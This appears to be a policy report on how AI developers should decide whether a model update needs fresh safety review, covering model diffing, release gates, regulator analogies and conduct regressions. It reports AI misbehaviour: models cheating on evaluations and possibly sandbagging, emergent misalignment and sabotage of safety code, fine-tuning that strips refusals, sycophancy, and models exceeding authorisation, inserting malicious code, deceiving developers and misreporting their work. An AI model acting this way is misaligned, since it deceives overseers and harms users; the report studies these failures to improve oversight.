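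A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the study's 10-point margin. The right margin depends on what the test is for, and 10 points would be very wide for a test of help with weapons.

Paired tests also need some tasks on which the two versions get different results. If both versions fail every task, as may happen on the most dangerous ones, the developer has to work out how high the true success rate could still be (see "How can a release gate work without a specification?").

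### What to hold fixed

A comparison can go wrong even when both versions answer the same questions. In one of Singh's examples, a change in how the software extracted a model's final answer raised its score on a mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the model's output was the same.

Comparisons can also be misleading if the grader is a language model and the developer updates it between reviews. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as an essay grader shifted scores by 133 points, about two-thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria. The developer may mistake such a shift for a change in the model under test.

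AI graders also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had one Qwen model mark other models' answers without an answer key. It judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Using the old version to grade its successor could therefore bias the comparison. A fixed answer key avoids this, and where there isn't one, the developer can use the same outside grader for both versions.

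If the developer runs both versions in the new harness, any ability the harness adds will raise both scores, so the comparison won't show it. That is the right design for measuring the effect of the new training. But reviewers approved the old version in its old harness, so a release decision also requires comparing that configuration with the one customers will get.

### Finding differences nobody thought to test

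All these methods depend on someone choosing the right questions. Model diffing is meant to reveal how two models differ without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed, so they don't have to reread the whole program.

The simplest approach compares only the models' outputs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another language model described how each pair of responses differed, and software grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses, such as "model A uses more tables". The researchers then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

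They tried this on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found differences that Google had not documented. The share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in a newer preview, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. These changes are harmless, but the researchers found them without specifically looking for tables or equations.

The method did less well with hidden behaviour. It detected that one model gave harmful advice after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, although only 3.4% of the test responses contained such advice. It missed that a second model had been trained to assume the user was a woman, because that model never stated the assumption in response to the prompts used. Kempf and colleagues conclude that such methods aren't yet tested well enough to serve as safety audits on their own. Everyday prompts would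 also be unlikely to reveal a new skill at attacking power stations.

Other methods can pick up changes that don't appear in the text a model writes. Before a model produces each word or part of a word (a token), it gives every possible token a score. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary web text and recorded which tokens' scores rose most after fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score than the base model does, even when the text is about something else. The method outperformed an earlier one that reads the models' internal activity, including when the fine-tuning data was mixed with twice as much ordinary text.

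In models with planted biases, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases in a single pass, without testing for any of them. That is too few for a final safety check, but it gives an investigator a useful start. In an earlier exercise with 52 hidden biases, some teams failed after tens of hours of work. The method requires both versions to divide text into the same tokens, as most updates within a model family presumably do.

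Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models' internal activity using a tool called a crosscoder. It breaks that activity down into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and identifies those that only one model has. Their version also works on models with different architectures, so a developer could use it when a new generation isn't built on the old one. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a Qwen model, one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When they strengthened or suppressed such features, the models' behaviour generally changed as expected.

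In tests on synthetic data, their tool found more of the real differences than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false alarm. They suggest that model diffing might have revealed the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release, but nobody has tested that.

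*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that some apparent differences between models can come from how researchers train the crosscoder. Researchers can check for such false alarms by running the tool on two identical copies of a model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports such a test on Llama 3.1, in which the tool found no meaningful differences. It is also hard to say which method is best because researchers test them on different tasks and score them differently, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out.

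Most of these results come from models much smaller than the ones that raise serious safety concerns. For now, a developer should use model diffing, along with its training data records, to decide what else to test. If diffing shows nothing unusual, the developer can't assume that the update is safe, because each method either has missed differences that researchers planted or hasn't been tested in a comparable way.

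### Compare with the last version that had a full review

The choice of which earlier version to compare against matters as much as the choice of measure. Suppose a developer requires a full review when the L1 distance reaches 1.0, and then releases four updates that each raise the model's abilities by a total of 0.3. If each update is compared only with the version just before it, none of them triggers a review, even though the fourth is 1.2 away from the version that preceded all four.

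| Update | L1 from the previous version | L1 from the reviewed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The developer will never do another full review if it only compares each update with the one before, whereas comparing each update with the reviewed baseline triggers a review at the fourth. Anthropic's old fourfold rule had the same advantage, but it measured effective compute, while a profile measures the model's abilities.

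L1 is most useful when small gains build up across different abilities. If each of the four updates improved a different ability by 0.3, the L∞ distance from the baseline would still be only 0.3 after the fourth, while the L1 distance would be 1.2. A developer could therefore set a limit on each distance, using L∞ to catch a sudden jump in any one ability and L1 to catch gradual change.

Equivalence tests can also miss a change that builds up over several updates. If a developer shows that each of five updates is within 2 points of the version before it, the fifth could still be almost 10 points better than the baseline. Medical regulators face the opposite problem, which statisticians call "bio-creep", where a product gets slightly worse with each approved change. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated several rules for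 approving successive updates to medical software. Bio-creep occurred regularly unless the rules controlled the overall rate of errors, and the rules that did so still approved most of the useful updates.

To compare an update with the last fully reviewed version, a developer has to keep that baseline running, along with its test harness, its individual answers and the grader that marked them. The developer should also change the baseline only after another full review. If an update could become the baseline by passing a short check, the developer would end up comparing each version with the one before.

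### Nobody has set the threshold

The threshold of 1.0 in these examples is invented. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a policy decision for both the profile distance and CAPA. They say that setting it may require data they did not have on how many altered models would count as new at each threshold. The lack of an established threshold also affects the proxy measures in the previous section, because their limits are supposed to be derived from that threshold.

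A developer can set the trigger for a new review without waiting for a regulator. It can first compare repeated runs of the baseline model, because even identical models can give different answers on different hardware, and a trigger within that range would fire at random. It can then calculate the distances for its own past updates and identify those where a full review led to changes in the safeguards. The trigger should be lower than the smallest distance among those updates. However, a developer may have only a few such cases, and the next dangerous update may not resemble them.

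For tests of a particular danger, the margin can depend on how close the baseline is to a capability threshold. Suppose a developer has decided that a score of 60% on a cyber test means a model may have crossed the threshold. If the baseline scored 40%, the developer only needs to rule out a gain of 10 points, which takes about 62 questions at 10% disagreement. If the baseline scored 57%, the developer needs to rule out a gain of 2 points, which takes about 1,550 questions. Few developers will have that many good cyber tasks, so an update to a model this close to the threshold should probably go straight to full review.

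## How can a release gate work without a specification?

Comparing an update with its reviewed baseline shows how much the model has changed. A release gate also needs a condition that the update either meets or fails. In older industries, engineers usually take that condition from a specification, which states what a product should do and within what limits. Nobody can yet write one for a trained model's abilities, because the developer chooses the data and the training method, then tests the model to find out what it can do.

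Two US rules, one for aircraft and one for medical software, show how regulators use a specification and which parts of their approach an AI developer could borrow.

### Changing an approved aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA (2000) revised its rules on changed designs because it was seeing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to approved ones. AI developers are now in a similar position.

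The main rule is section 21.101 of Title 14, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of applicable regulations*. By default, the change and every area it affects must meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies, even if the original design only had to meet older ones. The manufacturer may use older standards for:

- a change that the FAA finds not to be significant;
- parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect;
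- affected parts for which the current standards would add little safety or would be impractical.

The FAA judges a change together with all previous relevant design changes, so a manufacturer can't escape the current standards by making a large change in small steps. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2011) calls for a new certificate when a change in design, power, thrust or weight is even larger, so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat almost the whole investigation.

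An AI developer could copy two of these ideas directly by counting changes from the reviewed baseline and writing down the assumptions behind each approval. If it approved a model on the assumption that the model couldn't carry out a long cyberattack unaided, an updated version that can needs a new review, however little training the update took.

The exemption for unaffected parts is much harder to copy. An engineer who replaces the cabin seats can use the design to show that the engines are unchanged, but a developer that fine-tunes a model on legal documents has no comparable way to show that the model's knowledge of biology is unchanged, so it has to test that knowledge again.

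The FAA can also impose special conditions when a design has a novel feature that existing standards don't adequately cover. It can do this in advance because the feature is in the design, but a model's new ability may be unknown until a tester or user elicits it.

### Approving changes to medical software in advance

Medical software is a closer comparison, because manufacturers retrain AI devices on new data. A manufacturer must generally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But under the U.S. Code, a change needs no new application if it follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already approved.

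The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the agency wants only a "limited number" of changes in each plan.

In the previous edition of the guidance, the FDA (2024) described hypothetical software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The manufacturer has approval to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original. If the retrained version meets those conditions, the manufacturer can release it without seeking approval again.

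In another version of the example, the retrained software can also predict that a patient will become unstable, which the old version couldn't do. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the plan has no method for testing predictions. The FDA would require a new application, even though the software still detects emergencies as well as before.

How a change is tested matters as well as the result. In an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer makes the planned change but checks it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it too has to apply again. A manufacturer that departs from its plan and sells the device anyway risks seizure or an injunction.

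When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with an existing one, the law also requires it to use the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. Applied to AI models, the same rule would allow the reviewed baseline to change only after another full review.

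### Advance approval needs a bound

A reviewer who approves a change before it exists needs to know the worst it could do. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written with the Canadian and British regulators, calls for plans to be "focused and bounded". Changes must stay within the device's original purpose, and the manufacturer needs a way to detect and reverse any that fail.

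This works largely because the device has a narrow purpose. Monitoring software can miss an emergency or raise a false alarm, and both errors are measurable. In the FDA's example, the new ability also mattered because the manufacturer wanted to sell it. But people can use a general-purpose model's abilities even if the developer doesn't advertise them.

For a model, the equivalent would be a limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change its behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no technique that provides one. They explain that with deep learning, nobody can in general guarantee, before seeing the new data, what a model will learn from it. This applies to fine-tuning and to most methods of editing or removing knowledge. This is their own view, not the European Commission's.

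A developer can still approve the procedure in advance. It could decide that every fine-tuned version of a model must reach set scores on certain tests, and that it will withdraw any version that later fails. But these limits would apply only to the test results, so the model could still gain an ability that the tests don't cover.

### Published rules for conduct don't fix abilities

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe how each company wants its models to behave, such as when to follow instructions and when to refuse. Although these documents may look like specifications, they don't set a limit on what a model can do.

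OpenAI's Model Spec bans political manipulation. A model could follow that rule perfectly and still be very persuasive, and the next version could be more persuasive without any change to the Spec. If someone then found a way around the safeguards, the amount of harm would depend on how persuasive the model was.

These documents are more useful for testing propensity, because they give testers a standard for judging the model's behavior. A model can fail that standard without becoming more capable. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its behavior (see "Can an update be unsafe without being more capable?").

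### Ruling out an ability by testing

Without a specification, developers rely on tests instead. They try to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and they release it with ordinary safeguards only if they succeed.

OpenAI sets scores for its automated tests in advance and calls them "indicative thresholds". The biology tests, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to the weapon's release, and include laboratory troubleshooting. If a model scores below all the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is below High and recommend no further action. Setting the scores in advance makes it harder for a team to see a worrying result and then decide that it was acceptable.

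According to OpenAI, some of the tests can help rule out a capability, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has it. For example, a model is unlikely to guide a novice through the whole process of growing a pathogen if it can't answer basic questions about it, but it might answer them all and still fail to help with the practical work.

A low score rules out the danger only if the skill tested is necessary for the harm and the testers get as much out of the model as an attacker would. The second assumption is especially hard to defend because a better harness can raise a model's score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

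This is a problem for the gate because ruling out an ability requires an upper bound. A developer can narrow the gap by testing under the conditions an attacker would have. For example, if the developer plans to publish the weights, OpenAI's framework suggests fine-tuning the model as part of the test, since attackers could fine-tune it too. The developer also needs a safety margin to cover the remaining gap. If a score of 60% would be worrying and better techniques might add 10 points within a year, the indicative threshold should be 50% or lower.

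A rule-out also becomes less reliable over time. Suppose a developer ruled out a dangerous ability in the baseline a year ago, and a short check now shows that an update is no more capable. The update may still be dangerous, because today's harnesses might elicit that ability from both models. The developer should test the baseline again with current techniques before relying on the old result. OpenAI says it watches for better techniques and reassesses its tests as needed, but its framework has no schedule for doing so.

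### How many failures are enough?

Tests of the most dangerous abilities often produce no successes, so a paired comparison doesn't help. Suppose an update fails all ten attempts at a cyberattack, as its baseline did. An update with a true success rate of 20% would still fail all ten about one time in nine.

The developer can instead calculate the highest success rate that is still consistent with the failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

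upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives about 26% for ten failures and about 5% for 60. For larger numbers, dividing three by the number of failures gives nearly the same answer.

Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
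|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 60 | 5% | 64% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

A developer can also base the amount of testing on how many attempts an attacker can make. To keep the chance of any success below 5%, the developer needs about 58 failed attempts in testing for each attempt available to the attacker. For an attacker with 20 attempts, that is about 1,170 failures. This may be feasible for an automated hacking test that takes a few minutes. It isn't feasible for a laboratory study with human volunteers, although repeated laboratory attempts would also be slow and expensive for an attacker.

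These figures assume that each attempt is independent, which is often untrue. If testers make six attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either can or can't do a given task, they have only ten independent results, not 60. The upper bound is then closer to 26% than to 5%. Repeated attempts can also be less useful to an attacker when they aren't independent. A model with an average success rate of 5% might always succeed against one target in 20 and never against the others, so an attacker who failed once would have to try a different target.

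Testing each stage of a task separately can give earlier warning. If a model completes each stage of a five-stage attack half the time, and the stages are independent, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time, and there is a 15% chance that 60 full attempts would all fail. Tests of the individual stages would reveal the problem almost at once. They would also show how close the model is to a large jump in its success rate for the whole attack, which would rise to 33% if the rate for each stage rose from 50% to 80%.

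### When a developer can't rule the ability out

A developer that can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability has to decide what to assume. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that the model has the ability, a practice called precautionary classification.

OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It treated the system as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity for a similar reason. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI launched with that cybersecurity rating.

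In August 2026, OpenAI acted on doubt about whether GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber ability, so it could begin strengthening its controls several weeks before it confirmed the rating.

Precaution restricts a developer much more at Critical than at High. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release and strong security during development. For a model at Critical, OpenAI says in its April 2025 framework that it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A developer therefore has a stronger incentive to conclude that it has ruled out Critical, and a mistake at that level would do the most harm.

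A precautionary rating also shifts the burden of proof for later models in the family. Under OpenAI's exemption for descendants of models below High, the developer must do more only if someone finds evidence of danger. The exemption no longer applies once OpenAI treats the parent as High, and the developer then needs evidence that a descendant lacks the ability before releasing it with weaker safeguards.

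For a small distilled model, this may be easy to show, because the model may fail even the simplest tests. For a stronger successor it will usually be impossible, so models in the family's main line are likely to keep the rating. This seems right as a default, since a successor is rarely less capable than a model that already raised doubts. But an overcautious rating can also persist, and biologists or security researchers may keep running into restrictions that were never necessary. Developers can reduce this problem by reassessing precautionary ratings when they have better tests.

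### Three ways a rule-out can fail

The most obvious problem is that a test can become too easy. When a model passes nearly every task, the result shows that its ability is at least as high as the test can measure, but not how much higher it might be.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has few long tasks for measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. A model that failed all five could still have a true success rate of up to 45% on tasks of that length.

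Models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This doesn't show that Sol was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. But if a model did sandbag, more attempts wouldn't help, because all 60 failures would have the same cause. OpenAI's framework calls for an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious estimate of how well the model would have done without it.

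The third problem is how to score attempts in which the model cheats. In METR's tests, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and on others it used its intermediate submissions to uncover hidden tests. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

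| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval, with an upper end of nearly six years of full-time work.

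Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when measuring what a model has shown it can do. It is less suitable for ruling out a capability, because a model that cheats on a task might still be able to do it without cheating.

Suppose a developer's gate required a time horizon below 24 hours. Sol would pass on the standard estimate and fail on the other two, so the release would depend on the scoring method. If the gate required the upper end of the interval to be below 24 hours, Sol would fail with every method. A gate meant to rule out an ability should use the upper end, because the developer needs to know how capable the model might be.

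### Do gates just become matters of judgement?

Sceptics can fairly object that this kind of gate is barely a rule. OpenAI decides by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how good the tests were, and Anthropic has acknowledged a similar problem with its threshold for AI research. If the tests are inconclusive, the decision falls to people whose company wants to release the model.

METR's evaluation of Sol supports this objection. METR concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, although it trusted none of its own three estimates. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's own test didn't establish the conclusion, though it may well be right.

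Defenders of these gates can reply that safety margins leave less to judgement. With a wide enough margin, a developer can misjudge a model's ability and still apply the right safeguards. OpenAI says it uses "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size in its frameworks, so outsiders can't tell whether a decision respected them. The FDA is stricter on this point and wants a plan to include specific criteria whenever possible.

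Outside testing also helps, because an outside evaluator has less to gain from a release than the developer does. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual restrictions and access to the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The section "How much review should each update get, and who decides?" covers how much authority outside evaluators should have over a release.

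An evaluator can have good access before release and still have doubts. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Checking for that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

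A developer can limit its own discretion by deciding how it will assess the evidence before it tests an update. It could fix the tasks, the number of attempts, the treatment of cheating and the highest upper bound it will accept. It could also commit to the stronger safeguards whenever the results don't meet these criteria. Choosing the tasks and limits would still take judgement, but the developer would have to choose before knowing which choices would let the update through.

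## Can an update be unsafe without being more capable?

Checking an update only for capability means assuming that it will behave as well as the reviewed baseline. But training that changes a model's style or knowledge can also change its honesty, caution and refusals, because they all depend on the same weights. Any of these behaviors can get worse while the model's capability scores stay level.

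OpenAI's April 2025 framework ties review to capability thresholds. Ten days after publishing it, OpenAI finished rolling out an update with a problem unrelated to any threshold. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI regularly updates the models in ChatGPT without renaming them. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, mostly to personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, combines them, and evaluates the combined model.

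The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

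The updated model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which is dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

Before the launch, the offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to different versions, also seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had discussed internally but had not asked them to look for. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy.

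OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions, and it launched the model because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to please users would do well on such a test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a second account, dated 2 May, it also cited failures in the review and the way the changes had interacted with each other.

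A more thorough capability review would not have helped. OpenAI checked for severe risks such as cyberattacks only in models that might be at the frontier. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but in this case the user was the person at risk. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its overall progress.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first promise matters most because it would let testers' doubts outweigh good A/B results, though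 OpenAI did not say how strong those doubts would have to be.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The GPT-4o update was meant to change the model's personality, so reviewers had an obvious reason to examine it. Experiments show that training on a narrow technical task can also change a model's behavior in unrelated areas.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

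Two controls help explain the result. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. A model trained on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned if the requests in its training data said the code was for a security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to have mattered more than the code itself. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. Without the phrase, the model almost never gave misaligned answers, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have seen almost nothing wrong.

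In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Even a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, showed some misalignment, so a model doesn't need to be highly capable for this to happen.

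OpenAI researchers proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona" that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. On this view, the model learns from the bad examples what sort of character it is playing, then plays that character in other situations. Further training on just a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's behaviour.

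Developers don't normally train their products on deliberately harmful examples, which limits what these experiments show about ordinary updates. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes an experiment closer to normal practice. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in other ways. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in ordinary chat but not in tasks where it acted as an agent, so it would have passed a conduct test made up only of conversations.

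A process trigger based on compute would miss a fine-tune on 6,000 examples, and so would a capability trigger unless the fine-tune made the model more capable.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

An update can also make a model easier to misuse without much changing how it behaves towards ordinary users. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning can also have a weaker version of this effect unintentionally. After training on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests rose from about 5% to more than 30%, and that of Llama 2, an open model, rose from 0.3% to about 16%.

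In a follow-up, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that safety training had mostly changed the first few words of a model's answers. If an answer begins with a refusal, the rest of it continues the refusal. Fine-tuning can easily change those opening words, and the model still has the knowledge it had been refusing to share.

These models are old, and developers have since improved their training and the separate filters that screen requests and answers. But regressions still occur. OpenAI observed weaker resistance to jailbreaks in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the system card for the two models, which OpenAI released in November 2026. The company adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, and thezvi thinks this partly solved the problem. The cause may differ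 from the one Qi and colleagues studied, but in either case a developer reviewing a release can't assume the baseline's refusal results still hold without testing the new weights.

Updates that seem only to remove something, such as compression and unlearning, may also make a model easier to misuse because they alter the weights that produce refusals. The danger depends on what the model can still do. In biology, losing refusals could allow a great deal of damage if OpenAI rates the model High, but little if the model is weak.

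### GPT-6.1 Astra: a better model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a point release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved. It was due in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra and was planned for use in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

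GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But in tests it sometimes continued without asking the user for permission, or used outside tools and services when doing so could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes failures to disclose accurately what it had and had not done.

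Some of this may be a side effect of an improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before finishing a difficult task. Jain described a trade-off between a model that pushes through obstacles and one that stops at the limits it is given. A more persistent model will score higher on long tasks, so the same trait could count as a gain on a capability test and a fault on a conduct test.

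Capability did not decide the release in this case. OpenAI already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so a successor had no further threshold to cross in that area. But the case does not show an update becoming unsafe while its abilities stayed the same.

OpenAI soon released another model with the same version number. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in programming, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. It was clearly more capable than GPT-6 Sol, the model it upgraded, and more than doubled its score on one science benchmark. It also behaved better. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives these results from OpenAI's tests, in which "Astra" appears to mean the released GPT-6 Astra:

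| Conduct test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get round a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

Both 6.1 models were more capable than the versions before them, yet one behaved better and the other worse. A reviewer could not have told from the capability scores which one to hold back.

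Whether an update passes also depends on the standard used. GPT-6.1 Sol easily meets a rule that an update must be no worse than its predecessor. Under an absolute limit, someone would have to decide whether it is acceptable for the model to try to get round a warning in almost a quarter of test cases. OpenAI does not appear to have published test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or whether GPT-6.1 Sol had to meet the same standard.

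OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI cancelled the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. According to thezvi, the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that without the figures for GPT-6.1.

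### Why a hard limit on conduct is difficult to set

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before making conduct tests a condition of release. Good behavior in a test shows only that the model behaved well in that test, whereas completing a task in a capability test shows that the model can do it.

Two tests of unauthorised behaviour ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own simulations of similar events and found Astra adding malicious code to software outside its assigned task and inventing identities to deceive the developers, the newsletter Transformer reported.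 In those simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack without authorisation, according to Mint.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, told readers not to be reassured by rates that suddenly fall to about zero. He thinks they suggest that OpenAI suppressed particular behaviours without removing their causes. If he is right, a test becomes less informative once a developer has trained against the failures it measures. The result of the institute's simulation fits his explanation, though a difference in the tasks could also have produced it.

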